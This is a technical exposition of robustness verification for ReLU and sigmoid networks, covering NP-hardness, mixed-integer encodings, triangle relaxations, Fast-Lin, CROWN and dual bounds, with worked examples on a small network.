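In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave a reason to doubt that there is a fast method for finding the right region without trying them all. They argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

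The hardness argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. Let q_1, q_2 and q_3 be the three values in a clause. Then

ReLU(1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3)

is 0 if at least one of them is 1, and 1 if all are 0. One neuron per clause thus tests the whole formula, and an input that passes every test is a solution.

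A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the published argument handles incorrectly. Katz and colleagues added a test meant to admit only values close to 0 or 1, but as printed it also admits 0.5. If every variable is 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause passes, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out problems in this step and repaired it. They note that an extended version of the *Reluplex* paper had also repaired it.

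A sound version can be written as a single output margin. Add a term for each variable x_k that is zero only at 0 and 1:

m(x) = Σ over clauses ReLU(1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3) + Σ over variables (0.5 − |x_k − 0.5|).

The absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(x_k − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x_k), so this is a network with one hidden layer. Let every x_k equal 0.5 in the starting input. At any ℓ∞ distance below 0.5, every term in the second sum is positive, so the answer cannot change. At distance 0.5, the margin reaches zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. The noise margin is therefore 0.5 if the formula has a solution and larger if it has none, so a fast method for computing noise margins would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

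NP-completeness also requires that a "yes" answer have a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed the input itself as the proof. Sälzer and Lange objected that this works only if some suitable input has a reasonably short description, and real numbers can have endless digits. Their proof instead specifies which piece of each ReLU is active, which fixes a linear region, and one linear program then checks whether that region contains a suitable input. If it does, a standard theorem on linear programs guarantees one with a short description, which fills the gap in Katz and colleagues' argument.

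By the same argument, the hard part is finding the right region, because the rest is a linear program once the region is known. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole problem takes polynomial time. Without such a bound, it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Approximating the noise margin can also be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured the quality of a certified radius by the approximation ratio, which is the true noise margin divided by that radius. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln n for all networks with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem concerns growth with n, not any particular size. The proof converts the set cover problem (find the fewest sets that together contain every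 element), which is known to be hard to approximate, into the problem of finding a network's noise margin.

The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm and, like NP-hardness, concerns the worst network of each size. An algorithm may do much better on the networks people train, so exact methods that are slow only on some inputs are still possible.

### One program with binary variables

A mixed-integer program can describe all the regions at once and let the solver choose among them. It needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation z. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output is y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Only unstable neurons, with l < 0 < u, need a binary variable g, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these constraints:

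y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·g,  y ≤ z − l(1 − g),  g = 0 or 1.

When g = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, and since y ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. When g = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0 this gives y = 0, and since y ≥ z, z cannot be positive. In each case the remaining inequality holds automatically because z lies between l and u. The encoding is therefore exact, and minimising t subject to all these constraints and a non-positive output margin gives the noise margin.

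The bounds have to be computed over a limited region of inputs. For the example network, a successful attack at x = 2 shows that the noise margin is at most 2, so it is enough to consider x between −2 and 2. The three pre-activations then lie in [−2, 2], [−2.5, 1.5] and [−3, 1]. All three neurons are unstable, so the program has three binary variables. At its solution, x = 1.3, all three neurons are active with outputs 1.3, 0.8 and 0.3, and the margin is 0.6 − 1.3 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.

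Checking a small radius is easier. Within radius 0.4, the second and third neurons are always off, so only one binary variable remains.

Binary variables can also express the condition that at least one rival catches up, which a single linear program cannot. Tjeng and colleagues give each rival a binary variable and require exactly one of these variables to be 1, which selects the highest-scoring rival. They use the same method for max-pooling, where a unit passes on the largest of several numbers. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear and need no binary variables. The program stays linear apart from the binary variables with an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ objective, but becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program with ℓ2.

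A solver usually begins by letting each g take any value from 0 to 1, which relaxes the problem to a linear program, and then fixes the variables step by step. Tighter bounds make this relaxation more accurate and leave fewer neurons unstable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute quick, rough bounds first, then use linear programs to compute tighter ones only for neurons that the rough bounds leave unstable.

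One experiment replaced the bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier verifiers had done. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, most of it spent computing the bounds.

### Exact results on trained networks

Tjeng and colleagues computed smallest perturbations exactly for 100 MNIST test images on two networks, one with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one with three, and every run finished. For the ℓ∞ norm, their program was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, which extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs.

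Weng and colleagues had earlier used Reluplex on the same two networks and compared its exact values with other methods. Their averages over 100 images show how much an exact answer adds:

| Hidden layers | Best certified radius | Exact value | Smallest perturbation found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 neurons | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 × 20 neurons | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

The certified radii, which come from relaxed linear programs, are less than half the exact values. The attack overestimates the exact values by about 4% on the smaller network and 19% on the larger one. These figures measure the distance to one randomly chosen wrong class. The noise margin is the distance to the nearest wrong class, so it can be smaller.

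For networks larger than the tiny ones with 40 or 60 hidden neurons, Tjeng and colleagues fixed the radius and checked only whether a perturbation within it could change the class, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. In the table, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1 for the MNIST networks and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Average time | Images settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
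| MNIST, convolutional, trained with a linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 100% |
| MNIST, same layout, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 97% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained with a linear-programming bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 99.7% |

A network's total size is a poor predictor of how long the solver takes. The network that took longest is the smallest in the table, and more than half of its neurons are unstable. The first two networks have the same layout, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. In both networks trained with a linear-programming bound, fewer than 3% of the neurons are unstable on average, which helps to explain how the solver could handle more than 100,000 ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive because that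 network misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed test images, and those images need no search.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that a radius search can use the answers at fixed radii. But the search must also test radii close to and above the noise margin, where more neurons are unstable than at a small radius. Success at radius 0.1 therefore does not show that computing the same networks' noise margins is feasible.

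### Sigmoid networks

All of these exact methods require activation functions made of straight pieces. A sigmoid is curved everywhere, so a sigmoid network has no linear regions, and no finite set of linear programs describes it exactly. *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies linear programming to such networks by enclosing each sigmoid between straight lines.

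The method starts from a box of allowed inputs and computes bounds on every pre-activation, layer by layer. For a neuron whose pre-activation lies between l and u, it takes the tangent to the sigmoid at the midpoint and shifts it up and down far enough to enclose the curve. It also limits the output to between the sigmoid's values at l and u.

The tangent 0.5 + 0.25z stays within 0.019 of the sigmoid for z between −1 and 1, so the inequalities enclose the sigmoid tightly. Over the wider range from −4 to 4, the error of the same tangent reaches 0.518. At z = 0, where the true output is 0.5, the inequalities then allow anything from 0.018 to 0.982. The linear version is almost useless when the pre-activation bounds are wide, and these bounds tend to widen from layer to layer.

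The linear program minimises the output margin over an enlarged set of network states, so a positive minimum proves that the network is robust throughout the box. Otherwise, Lin and colleagues run the real network on the input that the program found. If the class changes, the network is not robust in the box; otherwise the test is inconclusive. Repeating the test on boxes of different sizes can produce a certified radius, but not the exact noise margin.

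The proof is valid only if the program finds the worst input, but the final formulation that Lin and colleagues print finds the input that the network classifies most safely. To handle several rival classes together, it maximises a number t that every output margin must equal or exceed, and the solver chooses both t and the input. The result would always be positive, because the margins at the starting input are already positive, so every network would pass. Minimising the output margin separately for each rival, as the paper's earlier formulation implies, gives a valid proof. The tool left many questions unresolved in the experiments, which suggests that it did not solve the program as printed.

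In those experiments, the perturbations affected a 5 × 5 block in the top left corner of an MNIST image, 25 of its 784 pixels. Lin and colleagues report the share of images for which the tool either proved robustness or found an adversarial example. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the share was 87.9% on a 5-layer network, compared with 83.9% for the layer-by-layer bounds alone. On a 10-layer network, the shares fell to 34.7% and 14.2%.

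## Replacing activation functions with linear inequalities

An exact search needs a binary variable for every unstable neuron. Enclosing each activation function in linear inequalities removes these variables and leaves one linear program per rival class. If every program has a positive minimum, the network is still provably robust. The strength of this test depends on the bounds l and u on each pre-activation, and most of the computation goes into finding them.

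### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU neuron with pre-activation z and write h for its output. Suppose that z lies between l and u in the region examined, with l below 0 and u above 0. The graph of the ReLU then runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and climbs from there to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses it with three inequalities:

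h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The two lower bounds hold because ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. The upper bound is the line through the end points (l, 0) and (u, u), with slope u/(u − l). ReLU is convex, so its graph stays on or below this line between l and u. The inequalities describe a triangle whose corners all lie on the graph. Any convex set that contains the graph therefore contains the triangle, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter.

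The two lower edges of the triangle follow the graph exactly, so the error lies between the graph and the upper line. For negative z, the line rises while the ReLU stays at zero, so the error grows. For positive z, the error is

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l),

which shrinks as z increases. The greatest error is therefore at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1 it is 0.5, and with l = −0.1 and u = 1 it is only about 0.09. Bounds that barely cross zero do little harm. For a fixed width u − l, the worst case has zero in the middle, and the error is then a quarter of the width.

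Stable neurons need no relaxation, because their outputs are already linear in z.

The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle if its binary variable g may take any value from 0 to 1. The encoding contains the constraints h ≤ u·g and h ≤ z − l(1 − g). Multiplying the first by −l and the second by u, then adding them, cancels g and leaves (u − l)h ≤ u(z − l), which is the upper line. A mixed-integer solver that begins by relaxing its binary variables therefore begins with the triangle relaxation.

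Ehlers treats max-pooling in a similar way. If a unit outputs d, the largest of the numbers c_1, …, c_k, then d is at least as large as each of them. The others cannot fall below their own lower bounds l_i, which gives the upper limit

d ≤ (c_1 + … + c_k) − (l_1 + … + l_k) + max l_i.

### The full program

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write out the whole relaxed program for an ℓ∞ radius ε. Let the network have K hidden layers, and let w and b be the weights and the bias that turn the last hidden layer's outputs into the output margin against one rival. The program is

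minimise w·h_K + b

subject to

- x₀ − ε ≤ x ≤ x₀ + ε, for every input separately;
- z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k for every hidden layer k, with h_0 = x;
- h = z for every neuron with l ≥ 0, and h = 0 for every neuron with u ≤ 0;
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every unstable neuron.

The inputs, pre-activations and neuron outputs are all variables. The outputs can take any values inside the triangles, including combinations that no real input produces.

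For the example network at radius 0.6, the pre-activations x, x − 0.5 and x − 1 lie in [−0.6, 0.6], [−1.1, 0.1] and [−1.6, −0.4]. The third neuron is always off, and the program minimises 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂. It makes h₁ as large as its triangle allows, (x + 0.6)/2, and h₂ as small as possible, which is 0 up to x = 0.5 and x − 0.5 after that. The relaxed margin falls until x = 0.5 and then rises, so its minimum is

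0.6 − (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.05.

This is positive, so the network is robust within radius 0.6. The true smallest margin is 0.1. The program finds a lower value because it lets the first neuron output 0.55 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0.5.

### Bounds on the pre-activations

The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are affine in the input, so their exact bounds follow from the weights. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, the lower bound is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁ and the upper bound is w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖₁.

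For deeper layers, the quickest method is interval arithmetic. To find the smallest value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower bound of every term with a positive weight and the upper bound of every term with a negative weight. This is sound, but it treats the terms as independent even though they depend on the same input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and two neurons compute p = x + 2 and q = x + 1. Both are always on, with outputs from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2. If a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation p − q, its value is always 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 3, because it pairs the smallest p with the largest q and the largest p with the smallest q.

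Solving two linear programs per neuron avoids this error. One minimises the pre-activation over the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers, and the other maximises it. In the example, the constraints include p = x + 2 and q = x + 1, so both programs return 1. When earlier layers contain unstable neurons, the results are usually not exact, but they still account for the shared input.

Loose bounds in one layer produce looser bounds in the next. With the range from −1 to 3, the neuron looks unstable, and at z = 1 its triangle allows outputs from 1 to 1.5 instead of exactly 1. If a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation 1.2 − h, the true value is always 0.2, but the relaxed constraints allow anything from −0.3 to 0.2. This neuron therefore also looks unstable and needs its own triangle.

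The triangle relaxation can give much tighter bounds than letting each neuron vary independently within its range. Wong and Kolter used a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and random weights, and allowed perturbations of up to 0.05. One output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85. Bounds based on the triangle relaxation stayed close to this, but treating the neurons independently gave −11.68 to 13.47, a range about 600 times as wide as the true one.

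Ehlers combines the two methods, first computing bounds with interval arithmetic and then tightening them with two linear programs per neuron. The tighter bounds make the triangles smaller, so another round can tighten them again. Ehlers also adds the condition under test, here that the output margin is at most zero, so the bounds need to cover only inputs that might change the answer. In the example network at radius 0.8, the relaxed margin is zero or less only for x between 0.4 and about 0.533. The first neuron is always on in that interval, so it no longer needs a triangle, and the smallest margin in the next round is 0.1. No input can then satisfy the condition, which proves robustness at this radius. The relaxed program cannot prove this with bounds computed from the region alone.

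The drawback is the number of linear programs to solve. A network with 10,000 unstable neurons requires 20,000 programs for one round, at one input and one radius, before the one that bounds the output margin.

### One line above and one below

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, does without a solver. It keeps the upper line of the triangle and replaces the two lower edges with a single line parallel to it:

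uz/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With only one line on each side, the sign of a neuron's weight determines which line to use. Take the second neuron of the example network at radius 0.6. Its pre-activation, x − 0.5, lies between −1.1 and 0.1, so both lines have a slope of 0.1/1.2 = 1/12. Its weight in the output margin is +2. A smaller output lowers the margin, so a lower bound on the margin needs the lower line, (x − 0.5)/12. The first neuron has a weight of −1 and needs its upper line, (x + 0.6)/2. Substituting both gives

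m(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 0.6)/2 + 2(x − 0.5)/12 ≈ 0.217 − x/3.

The right side has a minimum of about 0.017, at x = 0.6. This is enough to certify the radius, although the full relaxed program gave a tighter bound of 0.05.

In a deeper network, the substitution starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. Replacing that layer's outputs with lines gives an expression that is linear in its pre-activations and therefore in the outputs of the layer before. Fast-Lin adds up the coefficients, uses their signs to choose the next lines, and repeats this until the expression depends only on the inputs. Its smallest value over the allowed perturbations then has a closed form, as for a linear classifier, even when those perturbations form an ℓ2 ball. Fast-Lin computes the bounds l and u for each layer in the same way, treating that layer's neurons as the output.

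Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, this backward substitution gives the same bound as solving a linear program with the same two lines per neuron. The loss of tightness compared with the triangle therefore comes from dropping one of its lower edges.

Weng and colleagues measured the loss on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, using one processor core and averaging over 100 images:

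| Layers and norm | Certified radius, Fast-Lin | Certified radius, linear programming | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, ℓ∞ | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| 2, ℓ2 | 0.633 | 0.752 | 0.13 s | 195 s |
| 3, ℓ∞ | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 1.1 s | 52.7 s |
| 3, ℓ2 | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.9 s | 714 s |

Fast-Lin gave up between 9% and 16% of the certified radius and ran between 47 and about 1,500 times as fast.

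The lower line can have a different slope from the upper one, since h ≥ az holds for the ReLU with any a between 0 and 1. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which allows the two slopes to differ. For ReLU, its adaptive version sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Compared with Fast-Lin, adaptive CROWN raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.00823 to 0.00997 on a 4-layer MNIST network and from 0.00134 to 0.00169 on a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network. The time per image roughly doubled in both cases.

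On the example network, however, CROWN's adaptive rule does worse than Fast-Lin. The second neuron has |l| much larger than u, so the rule sets a = 0, and the bound at radius 0.6 is 0.6 − (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0. CROWN certifies radii below 0.6, while Fast-Lin reaches 0.625. The flat line is closer to the ReLU over most of the interval, but it discards the second neuron's contribution near x = 0.6, where the bound is lowest.

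### Any valid multipliers give a certificate

A better slope exists for this neuron, and the dual of the relaxed program shows how to find it. By weak duality, any valid multipliers for the constraints prove a lower bound on the margin. For a radius ε between 0.5 and 1, we have h₁ ≤ (x + ε)/2, and the second neuron satisfies both h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Give the second of these bounds a share α of the weight and the other a share 1 − α. The result is h₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5), and therefore

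m(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + ε)/2 + 2α(x − 0.5).

The smallest value of the right side for x between −ε and ε is

0.6 − α − ε/2 − ε·|2α − 0.5|.

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a true statement about the network, but some of these statements are useless:

| α | Bound on the margin at radius 0.6 | Certified radii |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CROWN's adaptive rule) | 0 | below 0.6 |
| u/(u − l), here 1/12 (Fast-Lin) | 0.017 | below 0.625 |
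| 0.25 | 0.05 | below 0.7 |
| 1 | −1.6 | up to 0.5, where the neuron is still stable |

At α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel, and the bound equals the minimum of the full relaxed program. These multipliers therefore give the tightest bound possible with the triangle relaxation, and checking it takes one line of algebra.

Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has this form for networks of any depth, with one α for each unstable neuron. Evaluating it gives a valid bound in one backward pass, similar to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training. The pass starts from the output margin and carries coefficients through the transposed weight matrices. At an unstable neuron, it multiplies the coefficient by u/(u − l) if the bound uses the upper line and by α if it uses a lower one. Stable neurons leave the coefficient unchanged or set it to zero.

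Wong and Kolter set every α to u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best values. Weng and colleagues point out that, with this choice, Wong and Kolter's method computes the layer bounds by the same procedure as Fast-Lin, although the first is derived from duality and the second from parallel lines. Finding l and u again takes the most computation, requiring a pass for every input dimension and every unstable neuron.

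Because the calculation is differentiable, Wong and Kolter could also train networks to improve their certificates. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they could not certify any MNIST test images on an ordinary convolutional network, which misclassified 81.68% of them under attack. After training against the bound, the network misclassified 4.11% under attack and 5.82% lacked a certificate for the correct class, so its worst-case error rate must lie between those two figures. The error rate on unperturbed images rose from 1.07% to 1.80%. The accuracy of the relaxation can thus differ greatly between networks with the same layout.

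### Sigmoid, tanh and other curves

One line above and one below can also enclose the sigmoid and tanh. Both curves bend upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. CROWN uses a tangent on the side where the curve bends away from its tangents and a chord, the straight line between the end points, on the other side:

| Bounds on z | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any point between l and u | chord |
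| u ≤ 0 | chord | tangent at any point between l and u |
| l < 0 < u | line from the left end point that touches the curve at some z ≥ 0 | line from the right end point that touches the curve at some z ≤ 0 |

In the last case, a binary search finds the point of contact. If this point would lie outside the interval, the chord replaces the line.

CROWN's lines are much better than the shifted tangents of Lin and colleagues when the interval is wide. For a sigmoid with z between −4 and 4, CROWN's upper line starts at (−4, 0.018) and touches the curve near z = 1.54. At z = 0, the upper line has a height of 0.60 and, by symmetry, the lower line has a height of 0.40, while Lin and colleagues' inequalities allow anything from 0.018 to 0.982. CROWN's lines do worse at the ends of the interval. At z = 4, the upper line reaches 1.18, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1.

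The triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, but "tightest" has several meanings for a pair of lines around a curve. An upper line that lies below another over the whole interval is tighter, while two lines that cross inside the interval are harder to rank. *DualApp* lists two common measures of tightness: the area between the line and the curve, and whether the lines keep the output within the range of the activation function.

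Bounding lines with a smaller area between them can give a worse certificate for the network. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, whose pre-activations z are the sum and the difference of the inputs and so lie between −2 and 2. The smallest-area lines, 0.204z + 0.527 and 0.204z + 0.472, prove only that the output margin is at least −0.079, which leaves robustness unproven. Tangents at the two end points prove a margin of at least 0.177, although the gap between them at z = 0 is about 0.34, compared with 0.055 for the smallest-area lines. The upper tangent matches the sigmoid at z = 2 and the lower tangent matches it at z = −2, where the corresponding smallest-area lines are off by about 0.05. The network's weights determine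 whether accuracy matters more at the ends or in the middle.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two earlier tools on 20 networks. VeriNet, which minimises the area, had the larger average certified radius on 13 of them, and DeepCert, which uses somewhat different tangents, did on the other 7. The differences never exceeded 3%. Choosing the best lines for all neurons together is a non-convex optimisation problem. If all the weights are non-negative, however, a rule that treats each neuron separately is provably the best for the whole network.

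If the interval [l, u] is too wide, even the tightest lines can be loose over the part that real inputs reach. *DualApp* therefore estimates a second, narrower interval by sampling inputs or following gradients. It uses the narrow interval to choose the line's slope and the wide one to keep the line valid. In *DualApp*'s example of a small sigmoid network, one output ranges from 0.127 to 0.392, but the ordinary relaxation gives a range of 0.039 to 0.495, which is 72% wider.

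Another approach is to adjust the lines to suit the property being verified. Verifiers such as α-CROWN treat the slopes as variables and use gradient descent to improve the final bound. On the example network, this moves the slope of the second neuron's lower line towards 0.25. Adjusting the slope is simple for ReLU, because any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. For a curved activation function, each new slope needs an offset that keeps the line on the correct side of the curve, and methods that recheck this from scratch are too slow to run at every gradient step.

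Kern and colleagues solve this by computing the offset from the slope. For an activation function f and an upper line with slope s, they use

offset = the largest value of f(z) − sz for z between l and u.

If the offset is the largest value of f(z) − sz between l and u, the line sz + offset never falls below f on that interval, whatever the slope s. A lower line uses the smallest value instead. The maximum can only occur at l, at u, or where the curve's own slope equals s. The sigmoid's slope at a point with output y is y(1 − y), so its slope equals s where y = 0.5 ± √(0.25 − s). With s = 0.16, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.8, at z ≈ −1.386 and z ≈ 1.386. On the interval from −2 to 2, f(z) − 0.16z is about 0.439 at the left end, 0.561 at the right end and 0.578 at z ≈ 1.386, which is the maximum. The upper line is therefore 0.16z + 0.578, with the offset rounded up slightly for safety. For tanh,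 the points are z = artanh(±√(1 − s)). The paper prints arctan in place of artanh, which would make some offsets slightly too small and the resulting lines invalid.

Some activation functions have no such formula, including GELU, which the language models GPT-2 and BERT use. For these functions, Kern and colleagues enclose the curve between two piecewise linear functions, using a known limit on how fast it can change. They do this once, before the optimisation starts, and can then compute every offset quickly from the straight pieces. In their experiments, the method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier tools. It took 154 lines of code to support a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

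### Two ways to obtain a noise margin

The relaxed program tests one radius at a time, and a search over radii gives a lower bound on the noise margin. l, u and the triangles must be recomputed at each radius. Because the slopes of the lines change with ε, there is also no simple formula for the largest certified radius of a large network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues search by repeated halving in CROWN. Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, which extrapolates from the bound's rate of change and takes 5 or 6 steps per image in their MNIST experiments.

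For the example network, the relaxed minimum at a radius between 0.5 and 1 follows from the same steps as at 0.6. It lies at x = 0.5 and equals

0.6 − (0.5 + ε)/2 = 0.35 − ε/2.

At radius 2, the third neuron is unstable too. At x = 0.5, its triangle allows an output of 0.625 and the first neuron's triangle allows 1.25. The relaxed minimum is therefore 0.6 − 1.25 − 3 × 0.625 = −2.525.

| Radius asked | Relaxed minimum | Answer | Largest certified radius so far |
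|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.525 | unknown | 0 |
| 1 | −0.15 | unknown | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | robust | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.025 | unknown | 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.0375 | robust | 0.625 |
| 0.6875 | 0.00625 | robust | 0.6875 |
| 0.71875 | −0.009375 | unknown | 0.6875 |

The search converges to ε = 0.7, where 0.35 − ε/2 reaches zero. Every smaller radius is certified, so the noise margin is at least 0.7, and its true value is 1.3.

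It seems simpler to minimise the perturbation directly, as the exact methods do. The relaxed network needs bounds l and u, so we first have to fix an outer box of some radius R and compute the bounds for it. The program is then

minimise t subject to −t ≤ δ_i ≤ t, t ≤ R, the relaxed constraints for the outer box, and a relaxed output margin of at most 0.

The linear program's minimum t is a lower bound on the noise margin. Any real adversarial example inside the box satisfies all the constraints, so its size is at least t, and any outside the box is larger than R. If the program is infeasible, the whole box is certified.

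But the bound can be poor. With R = 0.8, the first neuron's pre-activation lies between −0.8 and 0.8, the second's between −1.3 and 0.3, and the third neuron is off. For x from 0 to 0.5, the smallest relaxed margin is

0.6 − (x + 0.8)/2 = 0.2 − x/2,

which reaches zero at x = 0.4. The program therefore returns 0.4, even though the radius search has certified 0.7 with the same kind of triangle.

With R = 1.5, the first neuron's triangle allows h₁ ≤ (x + 1.5)/2. The third neuron's pre-activation lies between −2.5 and 0.5, which gives h₃ ≤ (x + 1.5)/6. At x = 0, where both neurons really output zero, the program may choose h₁ = 0.75 and h₃ = 0.25. The relaxed margin is then

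0.6 − 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.9.

The unperturbed input already satisfies the condition for a changed answer, so the program returns 0.

| Outer radius R | Smallest relaxed margin at x = 0 | Result | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | infeasible | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | t = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | t = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.9 | t = 0 | 0 |

The bounds l and u hold over the whole outer box, but the program searches for a perturbation near its centre. The triangle's error is greatest at z = 0, where the first neuron starts, and it grows with R. Between R = 0.7 and R = 1, the program returns 1.2 − R, so a larger box makes the result worse. From R = 1.05 onwards it returns 0. The exact encoding with binary variables gave 1.3 with an outer radius of 2, because its solutions do not depend on how wide the bounds are.

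Just below R = 0.7, the program is infeasible, which certifies the whole box, but at R = 0.7 its result drops to 0.5. Getting the best result from direct minimisation therefore requires a radius search to find the largest R for which the program is infeasible.

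## Why the relaxed answer is incomplete

On the example network, the relaxed linear program certifies every radius below 0.7, although the noise margin is 1.3. At radii between 0.7 and 1.3, the network is robust but the program cannot prove it, because the smallest relaxed margin can occur at a combination of neuron outputs that no input produces.

### Certified, counterexample or unknown

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns "certified", a counterexample or "unknown". "Certified" is a claim of proof that no allowed perturbation changes the class. A counterexample is an allowed input that the network assigns to a different class. Anyone can check it by running the network.

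A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that is not robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Roth points out that relaxation-based verifiers are sound but fail to certify some robust inputs. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it answers every question with a proof or a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown".

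The mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues is sound and complete, while the relaxed linear program is sound but incomplete. A gradient attack finds real counterexamples but cannot certify robustness.

The 2021 survey by Shafique, Naseer and colleagues describes incomplete verifiers differently, as methods whose counterexamples are real but whose failure to find one is inconclusive. This is true of testing, which runs the real network on selected inputs. But when a relaxation encloses the network, finding no counterexample in the enlarged set proves that the network has none, while a counterexample found there may not exist in the network.

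### An impossible counterexample

The argument for incompleteness has four steps:

1. Every real run of the network (an allowed input together with the neuron outputs it produces) satisfies the relaxed constraints.
2. Some impossible combinations of inputs and outputs also satisfy them, because a triangle contains points that are not on the ReLU's graph.
3. The smallest relaxed margin may occur at an impossible combination.
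4. A relaxed minimum of zero or less therefore does not show that any real input changes the class.

The example network at radius 1 illustrates this. The first neuron's pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so its triangle allows outputs up to (x + 1)/2. The second neuron is also unstable, and the third never outputs more than 0. The relaxed margin is smallest at x = 0.5, where the program sets the three outputs to 0.75, 0 and 0:

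0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15.

In the real network, the first neuron outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the margin there is 0.1. No input within the radius has a smaller margin, so the network is robust and the linear program's counterexample cannot occur.

The output of 0.75 is a weighted average of two outputs the neuron actually produces, 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. A convex set that contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) also contains all their weighted averages, and a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second gives an input of 0.5 and an output of 0.75.

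The relaxation gap is the true smallest margin minus the relaxed one. In the example, the gap is ε/2 − 0.25 for radii ε between 0.5 and 1. At ε = 0.7 the gap equals the true smallest margin, 0.1, so the relaxed margin is 0 and the answer is "unknown" from there on.

| Radius | True smallest margin | Relaxed minimum | Relaxation gap | Network robust? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | yes | certified |
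| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | certified |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.25 | yes | unknown |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.675 | 0.775 | yes | unknown |
| 2 | −1.4 | −2.525 | 1.125 | no | unknown |

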